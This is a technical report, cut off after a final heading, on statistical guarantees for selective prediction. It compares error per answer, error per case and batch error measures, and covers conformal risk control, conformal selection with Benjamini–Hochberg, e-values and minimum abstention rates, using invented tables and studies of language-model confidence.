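# Statistical guarantees for selective prediction: average, high-probability and per-group error control

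## Prediction with the option to abstain

Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer some cases. Statisticians also call this classification with a reject option. A program that reads chest X-rays may report a diagnosis for most images and pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist, and a language model that answers customers' questions may hand some of them to a member of staff. Declining lowers the error rate among the answers the system does give, but leaves the other cases for someone else to handle. The operator sets the threshold for answering, and can use labelled data to choose one for which a stated error rate holds with a mathematical guarantee. Several kinds of guarantee have similar names, so an operator can easily end up with a different kind from the one they wanted.

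### Scores and thresholds

A selective predictor consists of a model $f$, which produces an answer $f(x)$ for every case $x$, and a rule for when to release that answer. The rule usually compares a confidence score $s(x)$, meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right, with a threshold $t$. The system answers when $s(x) \ge t$ and abstains otherwise. For an image classifier, the score is often the largest output of the softmax, the network's last layer, which turns raw values into positive numbers that sum to one. For a language model, it may be the percentage the model outputs when asked how sure it is.

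Let $X$ be a case drawn from the population the system serves and $Y$ its correct answer. The acceptance rate is the share of cases the system answers,

$$a(t) = P\big(s(X) \ge t\big),$$

and the error per answer is the probability of an error given that the system answered:

$$R(t) = P\big(f(X) \ne Y \mid s(X) \ge t\big) = \frac{P\big(f(X) \ne Y \text{ and } s(X) \ge t\big)}{a(t)}.$$

Both are properties of the population, so an operator can only estimate them from a sample. The operator also has to read them together, because a system that declines everything makes no errors, and its error per answer is undefined (zero divided by zero).

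Raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rate or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers the error per answer too, but if a few wrong answers get the highest scores, a stricter threshold can raise it by rejecting right answers while keeping those wrong ones. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give this as the reason the simpler calibration methods cannot control the error per answer.

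The score only has to rank the cases and need not be a probability, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) stress in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Any change of scale that preserves the order leaves the same sets of accepted cases available, at relabelled thresholds. Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that the standard corrections for a miscalibrated score preserve the order, so they cannot improve a bad ranking. The ranking can greatly affect the error rate. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two scores on the same kind of network: the largest softmax output, and a measure of how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. When the system answered 60% of the images, the first score gave 10% errors and the second gave more than 20%.

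### From costs to a target

Chow (1957), designing a machine to read printed characters, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In 1970 he published the optimal rejection rule and the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Suppose a wrong answer has loss 1, a right answer loss 0 and an abstention loss $c$. If the most probable answer has probability $p$, answering has expected loss $1-p$, so the system should answer exactly when $p \ge 1-c$. This rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that it is no longer optimal when the probabilities are estimated with error. The losses are also hard to set, as Geifman and El-Yaniv illustrate with the example of an autopilot handing the car back to its driver.

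El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped the costs and asked which combinations of acceptance rate and error per answer a learning algorithm can reach, with high probability, from a finite sample. They worked in an idealised setting where some classifier in a known family gets every case right. In that setting, a system that answers only where all the classifiers in the family that fit the data agree will never err. If the family is finite, the share of cases this system declines shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size. For linear classifiers, an infinite family, a system that must never err has to decline every case on some populations. Few real problems are free of noise, so an operator normally tolerates some errors and seeks as many answers as possible while keeping $R(t)$ at or below a target $\alpha$. *Optimal strategies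 for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, to distinguish it from Chow's model with costs.

The word "coverage" has two meanings in the literature. El-Yaniv and Wiener use it for the acceptance rate and call the error per answer "risk", and most work on abstention has followed them, with "selective risk" for the latter. In conformal prediction, a method outputs a set of candidate labels, called a prediction set, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. So "90% coverage" may describe a system that answers 90% of cases, with any error rate, or one that never abstains and whose prediction sets contain the true label 90% of the time. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes a method that accepts some cases and builds prediction sets for those, and it uses "coverage" for the share accepted. From here on, this report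 uses "acceptance rate" for the share of cases answered and "coverage" only for prediction sets.

### Why stated confidence is not a guarantee

Setting the threshold at 0.95 does not guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, because the score need not be the probability that the prediction is right. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that softmax outputs, which look like probabilities, may be badly overfitted to the training data.

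The confidence that language models state in words is no safer to rely on. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered study of 11 models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Subtracting a fixed amount from the stated confidence would not correct this, because the gap depends on difficulty. One of their tests asks for a person's age at death and the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. With the narrowest margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, but only 9.6% of their guesses fell within it. On easy tests they were underconfident. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored the stated probabilities by their mean squared distance from the outcome. Five models did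 worse than a guesser who picks one of the four options at random and always states 25%.

Later models differ a lot among themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 finance and insurance questions from a folder of documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated 90% or more on all 123 answers, 98.5% on average, and got 83% of them right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated 90% or more on 97 answers and got 92 of those right, against 18 of the other 26. A threshold of 90 would therefore have cut Fable 5's error per answer from 10.6% to about 5%, at an acceptance rate of 79%. For GPT-5.6-sol it would have changed nothing. (The grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower, and three runs of one question are hardly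 three separate pieces of evidence.)

Moving the threshold can fix only one of these two defects. If the score is too high across the board but still ranks the cases well, some threshold will give the error rate the operator wants, and the only difficulty is finding it. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error per answer is the same at every threshold. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six frontier models judge an author's age, found that for five of them stated confidence either did not predict whether the answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. The study covered one narrow task, but on such a task no choice of threshold would help.

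### Calibration data

The operator chooses the threshold using a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used to train the model. A model can get nearly all of its training cases right, with high scores, and still do much worse on new ones. The operator runs the model on each calibration case and records its score and whether the answer was wrong. Methods that control error within particular groups also require the group of each case, but none of the methods requires access to the model's internals.

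What links these cases to the next one is an assumption about sampling. The familiar version is that all of them, the next case included, are independent draws from one distribution. A weaker condition, exchangeability, is enough for some guarantees. Write $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$ for a case with its label. The cases $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ are exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$ of the indices,

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_m) \quad\text{and}\quad (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(m)})$$

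have the same joint distribution. In other words, the order in which the cases arrive carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. So does drawing files at random from a finite archive without putting them back, even though each draw then changes the odds for the next.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example that fits neither description. Restated in terms of errors, the example has two cases. The model gets both wrong with probability 1/8, both right with probability 1/8, only the first wrong with probability 3/8, and only the second wrong with probability 3/8. It gets each case wrong with probability 1/2, but if it gets the first wrong, the probability that it gets the second wrong drops to 1/4. The errors are therefore dependent, even though swapping the two cases leaves their joint probabilities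 unchanged.

If $n$ calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, and we sort all $n+1$ by a score without ties, the next case is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ positions. Bounds on average error rely on this fact. The usual proofs of high-probability bounds also require independent draws.

Either assumption can fail in ordinary use. If the calibration cases date from last year and the clientele has changed since, the order of the cases in time carries information. The model must also stay the same. Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that such a guarantee applies to the configuration the operator calibrated. A new model version or prompt can produce different scores and errors, and the old calibration set doesn't describe these until someone runs the new system on it.

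### A table of 2,000 cases

We will compare the guarantees on the same invented data. An operator has 2,000 calibration cases, 1,800 from group A (say, patients of a large hospital) and 200 from group B (say, patients of a small clinic). The table gives the outcome at five thresholds. At threshold 0 the system answers every case.

| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Acceptance rate | Errors per answer | Group A: errors / answers | Group B: errors / answers |
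|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 30% | 1.0% | 5 / 560 (0.9%) | 1 / 40 (2.5%) |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 2.0% | 16 / 940 (1.7%) | 4 / 60 (6.7%) |
| 0.80 | 1,400 | 49 | 70% | 3.5% | 37 / 1,300 (2.8%) | 12 / 100 (12.0%) |
| 0.70 | 1,700 | 80 | 85% | 4.7% | 56 / 1,550 (3.6%) | 24 / 150 (16.0%) |
| 0 | 2,000 | 160 | 100% | 8.0% | 120 / 1,800 (6.7%) | 40 / 200 (20.0%) |

The operator's target $\alpha$, which limits errors in the answers, is 5%. The failure probability $\delta$ is the largest chance the operator will tolerate that the calibration set leads to a threshold whose true error exceeds the target. It is also set to 5% here, but only for convenience.

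The score in this example ranks the cases well but is a poor estimate of the probability that the model is right. The model made 31 errors on the 300 cases that it scored between 0.70 and 0.80, so it was right on about 90% of them. An operator who read the score as a probability and set the threshold at 0.95 would answer 600 cases with 1% errors and abstain on a thousand more that the target might have allowed. At threshold 0.70, the error per answer averages 4.7% over all answered cases, but it is about 10% for those just above the threshold, with scores between 0.70 and 0.80.

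Of the listed thresholds with observed errors under 5%, 0.70 leaves the fewest cases unanswered, so it looks like the natural choice. Whether it is acceptable depends on which error is counted, over what randomness the limit holds, and for whom, none of which is specified by the phrase "at most 5% errors".

At threshold 0.70, the system makes 80 errors, which is 4.7% of the cases it answered and 4.0% of all cases, including the 300 it declined. A reader of the answers cares about the first percentage. An operator who tallies the harm done by the whole service may care about the second, or about the share of errors in a particular batch of answers.

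Both the calibration set and the next case are subject to chance. If the true error per answer at the 0.70 threshold were exactly 5%, a sample of 1,700 answers would contain 80 errors or fewer about three times in ten, so the observed 4.7% is weak evidence that the true figure is below the target. One kind of bound averages over both sources, so some calibration sets can yield thresholds with 7% errors if others yield 3%. An operator who calibrates only once may prefer a bound that holds for the calibration set in hand, except with probability $\delta$. For prediction sets, *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) also distinguishes between averaging over the next case and fixing its features in advance.

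The 4.7% error rate is an average across both groups, and group A supplies 1,550 of the 1,700 answers. The bound does not protect group B, which has 24 errors in 150 answers, or 16%, more than three times the target.

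## Errors per case, errors per answer and errors in a batch

At threshold 0.70, the error rate is 4.7% of answers and 4.0% of cases. The two rates are close because the system answers most of its cases, and the gap between them grows as it declines more.

### Cases and answers

The error per case is the probability that the system answers and is wrong:

$$C(t) = P\big(f(X) \ne Y \text{ and } s(X) \ge t\big) = a(t)\,R(t).$$

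Suppose a system answers 10% of its cases and gets half of those wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, it answers 100 and makes 50 errors, so its error per case is 5%. It meets a 5% target for error per case even though half its answers are wrong. In general, a bound of $\alpha$ on the error per case only guarantees that the error per answer is at most $\alpha / a(t)$.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, point out this limit in their own guarantee. Their program checks whether a software tool that an AI agent is about to call still behaves like the trusted version, and abstains when the evidence is unclear. The guarantee caps the probability of deciding and being wrong at $\delta$, so it caps the error rate among decisions only at $\delta$ divided by the probability of deciding. In one test with $\delta$ at 5%, the program decided in 78.4% of checks and made no errors, though the guarantee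 allowed errors in about 6.4% of those decisions. If it had decided in 10% of checks, the guarantee would have allowed errors in 50% of its decisions.

The error per case and the error per answer differed widely in an experiment in Kotte (2026), *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*. Kotte set each language model's threshold on trivia questions, then switched to questions from Google searches and used an adaptive rule to steer the error per case towards 10%. One model with eight billion parameters declined 91% of the new questions and got 34% of its answers wrong, but those errors were only about 3% of all the questions.

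The error per case is still the right measure for some purposes. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) calls it "marginal deployment risk" and recommends it for an operator with a fixed budget for harm. If each wrong answer costs £100 and 10,000 cases arrive each month, an error per case of 5% keeps the expected monthly cost to £50,000, however many cases the system answers. The error per case, $C(t)$, is also easier to control. It never rises with the threshold, because a stricter threshold can only remove answers, whereas the error per answer, $R(t)$, can rise.

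### The share of errors in a batch

Often the cases arrive together, as when a laboratory screens a library of compounds. Let a batch have $m$ cases, let $\psi_j$ be 1 if the system answers case $j$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $L_j$ be the loss from using the model's output on that case: 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected share of errors among the batch's answers is

$$E\left[\frac{\sum_{j=1}^m L_j \psi_j}{\max\big(1, \sum_{j=1}^m \psi_j\big)}\right].$$

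The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when the system answers nothing. The expected share is the false discovery rate, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995 for scientists who test many hypotheses at once. Bai and Jin let the loss take any value between 0 and 1 and call the result "selective deployment risk".

The error per answer is the expected number of errors divided by the expected number of answers. The batch measure is the average of the share of wrong answers in each batch, which can be very different. For example, a scanner might fail on half of all days. The system gives one answer on each day the scanner fails, which is wrong, and 99 answers on each other day, all correct. The average daily share of wrong answers is then 50%, but the error per answer is 1%.

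Such gaps need batches that differ in some systematic way. If the threshold is fixed and the cases are independent, each answer is wrong with probability $R(t)$ however many answers the batch contains, and only the batches without answers pull the average down. The expected share is therefore

$$R(t)\,\big[1 - (1 - a(t))^m\big].$$

For the system that answers 10% of cases and gets half of them wrong, the batch measure is 5% for a batch of one, 33% for a batch of ten and 49.7% for a batch of fifty. It equals the error per case when $m = 1$ and approaches the error per answer as $m$ grows. A guarantee on the batch measure is therefore weak if the batches are tiny and the system seldom answers. With the 85% acceptance rate at threshold 0.70, the batch measure almost equals the error per answer by a batch of three.

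The share of wrong answers in a single batch can be far from the average over batches. The expected share is 5%, for example, if every answer is wrong in one batch in twenty and the other batches have no errors.

### Conformal selection

Controlling the error on each case separately does not control the share of errors among the selected cases. *A constructive approach to selective risk control* (Gao, Hu and Zhao, 2024) shows this with hypothesis tests. Suppose a scientist tests $m$ null hypotheses, each at the 5% level, and all of them are true. Each test has only a 5% chance of a false rejection, but if the scientist rejects any hypotheses at all, 100% of those rejections are false. With 100 independent tests, this happens more than 99% of the time.

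The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure deals with this by making the cut-off depend on how many hypotheses it rejects. It starts from p-values, which are small when the data would be surprising under the null hypothesis. It sorts them from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and rejects the $k$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values.

Jin and Candès carried the idea over to predictions in 2023, in a method called conformal selection. The null hypothesis for a new case is that the model's answer is wrong, and rejecting it means releasing the answer. The p-value comes from the calibration errors that scored at least as high as the new case $x$:

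$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : f(X_i) \ne Y_i \text{ and } s(X_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

For any level $u$, the probability that the model is wrong on the new case and that $p(x) \le u$ is at most $u$. If we pool the new case with the $n$ calibration cases and rank all the errors by score, both events can happen only if the new case is among the top $u(n+1)$ errors. At most $u(n+1)$ of the $n+1$ pooled cases can rank that high, and under exchangeability the new case is no more likely to do so than any other.

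Answering whenever $p(x) \le \alpha$ therefore keeps the error per case at or below $\alpha$. In the table of 2,000 cases with a 5% target, the system can answer if at most 99 calibration errors scored at least as high as the new case, since $(1+99)/2{,}001$ is just under 5%. Only 80 errors scored 0.70 or higher, so the cut-off is below 0.70. The 300 cases under 0.70 contain the other 80 errors. If these are evenly spread, lowering the cut-off to include 19 more errors adds about 71 answers. The error per answer is then 99 in 1,771, or 5.6%, which is above the 5% target even though the error per case meets it.

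To control the batch share, the operator runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on the p-values. If 170 of 200 new cases score 0.70 or more, their p-values are at most 81/2,001, or 4.05%. The limit for 170 answers is $0.05 \times 170/200$, or 4.25%, so the system answers at least those 170 cases. If only 140 cases scored that high, the limit would be 3.5%, and a cut-off at 0.70 would fail. The procedure thus adapts to the batch's scores without needing its labels.

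### From p-values to e-values

Conformal selection treats an answer as either right or wrong, but many losses vary in size. A forecast of a patient's hospital stay, for example, may be off by a day or a month. Bai and Jin extend the method to such losses by replacing p-values, which bound probabilities, with e-values, which bound expectations.

An e-value is a non-negative random quantity whose expectation is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payoff from a £1 bet against the hypothesis at fair or worse odds. A payoff of £20 or more is strong evidence against the hypothesis, because its probability is at most 1/20 if the hypothesis is true.

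For selective prediction, the unknown loss $L_j$ takes the place of the hypothesis. A risk-adjusted e-value is a quantity $E_j \ge 0$ with

$$E[L_j E_j] \le 1.$$

$E_j$ can often be large only if the loss $L_j$ tends to be small when $E_j$ is large. The system trusts the model on case $j$ ($\psi_j = 1$) if $E_j \ge 1/\alpha$ and abstains ($\psi_j = 0$) otherwise. On every trusted case $\alpha E_j$ is at least 1, so $L_j\psi_j \le \alpha L_j E_j$. Since $E[L_j E_j] \le 1$, taking expectations gives $E[L_j\psi_j] \le \alpha$. This extends the bound on the error per case to any loss between 0 and 1.

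For a batch, the system finds the largest $k$ such that at least $k$ cases have $E_j \ge m/(\alpha k)$, and answers those cases. Each one adds $L_j/k$ to the average loss over the answered cases, and $L_j/k$ is at most $\alpha L_j E_j/m$. Summing over the $m$ cases and taking expectations again shows that the expected average loss is at most $\alpha$.

What remains is to build an $E_j$ with the required property. Let $A_i$ be 1 if case $i$ passes a score cut-off computed symmetrically from all $n+1$ cases, and 0 otherwise. Each case accounts for some share of the total loss among the cases that pass. The shares add up to at most 1, and exchangeability gives every case the same expected share, so

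$$E\left[\frac{(n+1)\,L_{n+1}A_{n+1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i A_i}\right] \le 1.$$

Removing the factor $L_{n+1}$ from the numerator gives a risk-adjusted e-value. The new case's unknown loss still appears in the denominator and affects the cut-off, so the method tries every possible loss from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest result.

For a target on the error per case, all this reduces to a short rule: answer if

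$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n L_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s(X_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With right-or-wrong losses, this rule is the same as conformal selection for a single case and as conformal risk control, which the next section covers. In the table, the cut-off with 99 errors above it gives an e-value of 2,001/100 = 20.01, just above the threshold of $1/\alpha = 20$.

The guarantee holds for any score fixed in advance, but a poor score leads to fewer answers. If some answers are worth more than others, the best score for the error per case ranks cases, in large samples, by expected loss divided by expected reward. For the batch measure, the best score ranks them by expected loss minus $\alpha$, divided by expected reward, because answering a case with a loss below the target allows a riskier one to be answered too.

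The batch version tends to answer fewer cases than its target allows. Bai and Jin address this by dividing the e-values by random numbers between 0 and 1. The bound still holds, and the system answers at least as many cases as before. However, a second run on the same batch may accept different cases.

### Three applications and a simulation

Bai and Jin tried the method, which they call SCoRE, on drug candidates, intensive-care patients and chest X-ray reports. They repeated each experiment 100 times and compared the average realised loss with a range of targets.

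The drug test used four datasets of molecular properties, the main one with 906 compounds. Each run used 40% of the compounds for training, 30% for calibration and 30% for testing. The loss for selecting an inactive compound was a score for how hard the molecule is to make, a proxy for wasted development cost. The test set overrepresented certain molecular weights, so the method had to estimate this shift and reweight the calibration data. The method kept average losses under control for both measures and still selected a useful number of compounds.

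For intensive care, the researchers sampled 10,000 stays from a hospital database and trained a model on half of them to predict the length of stay. They used 3,000 of the remaining stays for learning to predict the model's errors, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The loss was the squared prediction error. The X-ray test used only 100 calibration reports and 200 test reports in each run. A language model wrote the reports, and the loss counted disagreements with a radiologist's report over 14 findings, with half weight for findings that the radiologist's report did not mark as present. In both applications the average loss was close to the target and did not notably exceed it.

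The theorem predicts these results when its assumptions hold, and random splits of one dataset come close to guaranteeing exchangeability. Only the drug test departed from exchangeability, and the researchers designed that shift themselves. The averages over 100 runs also do not show how much individual runs varied. The experiments are more informative about how many cases a system must leave unanswered to meet the guarantee. In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases, SCoRE answered far more cases than rules that add a safety margin for every threshold on a grid. One of those margins, at a failure probability of 5%, is 6.4 percentage points, so a system using it with a 5% error target could never answer. However, the margins provide a guarantee for the particular calibration set used, which SCoRE does not.

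Weighting by reward made little difference in the real applications, apparently because it barely changed the ranking, but it clearly increased the total reward in some of the simulations.

### Prediction sets with a single label

A tempting shortcut starts from a method that outputs prediction sets with 90% coverage. When the set contains a single label, the system gives it as the answer; otherwise it abstains. One might expect 90% of these answers to be right, but coverage is an average over all the sets. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

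| Prediction set | Cases | Sets that miss the true label | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 400 | 80 | 20.0% |
| Any other size | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

Coverage is exactly 90%, and the error per answer is 20%. This pattern is plausible because a model that is confident but wrong tends to produce one wrong label, while a less confident model lists several and so is more likely to include the right one. In the worst case, all 100 misses are among the 400 answers, and the error per answer is 25%, which is the miss rate divided by the acceptance rate. If only 100 sets had a single label, every answer could be wrong and coverage would still be 90%.

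Statisticians met the same problem with confidence intervals. Gao and colleagues describe an analyst who has 20 estimates and wants to know which of the underlying quantities are negative. She computes one-sided intervals at the 70% level and keeps the eight that exclude zero. The 70% no longer applies to those eight, because she chose them based on where their intervals lie. A correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli raises the level to $1 - 0.3 \times 8/20 = 0.88$, or 88%. This widens the intervals, and two of them now include zero. If she drops those two, she has made another selection and must raise the level again, to 91%. All six remaining intervals still exclude zero, so she can stop.

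Gao and colleagues prove that this loop always ends with the same hypotheses that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure rejects. The corresponding remedy for a selective predictor is to control the error among its answers directly, as conformal selection does, instead of inferring it from coverage.

### The least a system must decline

However good the method, a model that makes too many errors has to decline some cases. Let $\mu$ be the model's expected loss when it answers everything, $M$ the largest possible loss, and $a$ the acceptance rate. Suppose the expected loss per answer is at most $\alpha$, with $\alpha < M$. The answered cases then contribute at most $a\alpha$ to $\mu$, and the declined cases at most $(1-a)M$:

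$$\mu \le a\alpha + (1-a)M, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1 - a \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

If $\mu \le \alpha$, the floor is zero. Otherwise, a system reaches the floor only if every case it declines has the maximum loss, which requires enough such cases and a score that identifies them. For a target on the error per case, the same argument gives a slightly lower floor, $(\mu-\alpha)/M$.

If the true error rate is the 8% observed in the table of 2,000 cases, a system must decline at least $0.03/0.95$, or about 3.2%, of cases to keep errors to 5% of its answers. A system that could recognise its own errors would meet this target by declining 64 of them, leaving 96 errors in 1,936 answers. At a threshold of 0.70, the model declines 300 cases, 220 of which it would have got right.

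Kotte applied the formula to language models that extract information, answer questions or choose among options. In one task the model marks the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The loss is 1 minus the F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names that the model found. The largest model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, had an average loss of 0.24. Some texts had the maximum loss of 1, so for a target of 0.10 the floor is

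$$\frac{0.24-0.10}{1-0.10} = 15.6\%.$$

No score or calibration method can bring the loss per answer down to 0.10 on this task while declining fewer cases.

Kotte then checked 159 combinations of model, dataset and target in which $\mu$ exceeded $\alpha$. Abstention never fell below the floor, either in the 35 instances where a method had certified a threshold or for a hypothetical system that sees the true losses. Since the floor follows from arithmetic, a violation would have pointed to a programming error or to sampling noise. The audit was harder on a rival formula, $1-\alpha/\mu$, which would require 58% abstention in the example above. The hypothetical system undercut it in 156 of the 159 combinations. (Declining that share of cases at random would bring the error per case down to $\alpha$, which is a different goal.)

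Kotte also says that the floor predicts observed abstention, but the predictions were poor. The table compares the floor with observed abstention for the name-marking task at a target of 0.10, using the best score for each model in an early run of the experiment.

| Model | Loss when it answers everything | Floor | Observed abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.42 | 35.6% | 93% |
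| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.33 | 25.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.26 | 17.8% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.24 | 15.6% | not reported |

The floor for the 14-billion-parameter model is half that for the smallest model, but observed abstention stays near 100%. Of the other models in that run, one abstained on every input. Another abstained on 69%, but its test loss of 0.13 exceeded the target.

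Much of the gap comes from the scores. On this task, two scores based on the probabilities of the model's words ranked a good output above a bad one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among ten sampled answers did so 71% of the time. If a score is unrelated to the loss, the only way to meet a target below $\mu$ is to decline everything. The spread of the losses also contributes to the gap. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25, the floor is one third, but even a perfect ranking has to decline half the cases, because many of the declined cases have only moderate losses. A certificate based on a finite calibration set also needs a safety margin, which widens the gap further.

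The floor was more useful for identifying the tasks where a certificate was achievable. At a target of 0.10, none of the 157 combinations of model, dataset and score for marking names, answering questions or choosing among options received a certificate, and $\mu$ was well above the target in all these tasks. For filling in structured records, where the average loss was 0.033 and the floor was nearly zero, the most successful of three methods certified 19 of 22 combinations. The 72-billion model was first certified for marking names at a target of 0.25, just above its $\mu$ of 0.24, and at 0.30 it no longer had to decline anything.

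An operator can therefore estimate $\mu$ before calibration and see the minimum abstention a target will require. The estimate has sampling error, so Kotte's correction lowers this floor. With 1,000 labelled cases and a 10% failure probability, it does so by about 4.3 percentage points, which would reduce 15.6% to 11.3%. The correction assumes the losses vary as much as possible, so it can be far too cautious when errors are rare. For the table of 2,000 cases at a 5% failure probability, it reduces the 3.2% floor to zero, although 160 errors would be more than six standard deviations above the 100 expected if the true error rate were 5%.

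## Guarantees that hold on average

An operator who has decided which error to limit must still choose a threshold using a finite sample. The weakest guarantee is a bound on the expected error, averaged over the draw of the calibration set and the next case. A short rule achieves this for the error per case. Bounding the error per answer is harder, and the published proof for one popular rule was wrong.

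### Conformal risk control

The rule comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). Conformal prediction bounds the chance that a prediction set misses the true label. The paper extends it to any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as some setting becomes more cautious. For a selective predictor, that setting is the threshold.

As before, $L_i$ is 1 if the model is wrong on case $i$ and 0 if it is right. Let $A_i(t)$ be 1 if the system answers case $i$ at threshold $t$ and 0 if it abstains. The product $L_iA_i(t)$ is 1 only for a released error, so its expectation is the error per case. The operator lists some candidate thresholds in advance, including one so high that the system declines everything, and picks the lowest $t$ for which

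$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n L_i A_i(t)}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

This is the previous section's rule for the error per case, written as a choice of threshold. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next case, whose label the operator does not know, may be an error. If the loss can be as large as $B$, $B$ replaces the 1.

In the table of 2,000 cases, the fraction is 81/2,001, or 4.05%, at threshold 0.70 and 161/2,001, or 8.05%, at threshold 0, so the rule selects 0.70 from the five listed thresholds. The allowance makes little difference here, but with very few calibration cases it can force a system to decline every case. With 18 calibration cases and no errors, for example, the fraction is 1/19, or 5.3%, which exceeds a 5% target. A system with that target needs at least 19 calibration cases before it can answer any case.

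The proof compares the chosen threshold $\hat t$ with one that nobody can compute. Suppose the operator also knew the label of the next case, and let $t^*$ be the lowest candidate at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$. The next case adds at most 1 to the total, so any threshold that passes the operator's test passes this one too, and $t^* \le \hat t$. A higher threshold can only remove answers, so the next case's loss at $\hat t$ is no greater than its loss at $t^*$. Finally, $t^*$ depends on the $n+1$ cases without regard to their order. Under exchangeability, the next case therefore has the same expected loss at $t^*$ as any of the others:

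$$E\big[L_{n+1}A_{n+1}(\hat t)\big] \le E\big[L_{n+1}A_{n+1}(t^*)\big] = E\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_iA_i(t^*)\right] \le \alpha.$$

The argument does not depend on the quality of the score or the shape of the distribution. If the population changes after calibration, weighting the calibration cases can sometimes restore the guarantee.

The rule also keeps the expected loss close to the target $\alpha$. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$ if the draws are independent, the threshold can vary continuously, and the target is low enough to affect the choice of threshold. With 2,000 cases and a 5% target, the average error per case then lies between 4.9% and 5%.

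The middle step of the proof, from $t^*$ to $\hat t$, needs a loss that never rises with the threshold. Without this condition, the same rule can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum for some losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) works out when this happens in an artificial example where the losses at different thresholds are independent of one another. The rule fails when there are many thresholds and little calibration data. Suppose each of 100 thresholds has a true loss rate of 10%, the target is 5%, and there are 100 calibration cases. Any one threshold has only a 2.4% chance of showing four errors or fewer and so passing the test. But the chance that at least one of the hundred passes is 91%, and the expected loss is 9.1%. With ten thresholds, the expected loss is 2.1%, which is within the target. With 1,000 calibration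 cases, the problem practically disappears even for a hundred thresholds.

### The error per answer as a linear loss

The error per answer, $R(t)$, is a ratio of two expectations, and conformal risk control needs an average of losses that belong to single cases. Multiplying out the ratio gets round this. As long as the system answers some cases,

$$R(t) \le \alpha \quad\text{exactly when}\quad E\big[g(t)\big] \le 0, \qquad g_i(t) = (L_i - \alpha)\,A_i(t).$$

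This linear loss is the error minus $\alpha$, counted only when the system answers. With a 5% target, a wrong answer adds 0.95 to the loss, a right answer subtracts 0.05, and an abstention adds nothing, so nineteen right answers offset one wrong answer.

| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Total linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | −24 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 20 | −30 |
| 0.80 | 1,400 | 49 | −21 |
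| 0.70 | 1,700 | 80 | −5 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 160 | +60 |

As the threshold decreases, the total falls and then rises, because each right answer lowers it and each error raises it. Threshold 0.70 still passes the obvious test, since the total would be −4.05 even if the next case were an error.

The proof no longer works. If the model gets the next case right and the score is between $t^*$ and $\hat t$, the system answers at $t^*$ and receives the credit of 0.05, but abstains at $\hat t$ and receives nothing. The more cautious threshold then has the higher loss, so the inequality in the middle of the proof can be reversed.

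For losses of this kind, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing each case's loss at $t$ with its worst value at $t$ or any stricter threshold. The new loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, which restores the guarantee. They warn that the method is only powerful when the original loss is nearly monotone. It is useless for the error per answer, because every right answer becomes an abstention at some stricter threshold, so its worst value is zero and all the credits disappear. The total can then never fall below zero, but the rule requires it to be at most −0.95 to allow for the next case, so the system declines every case, however good the model is.

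### Stability in place of monotonicity

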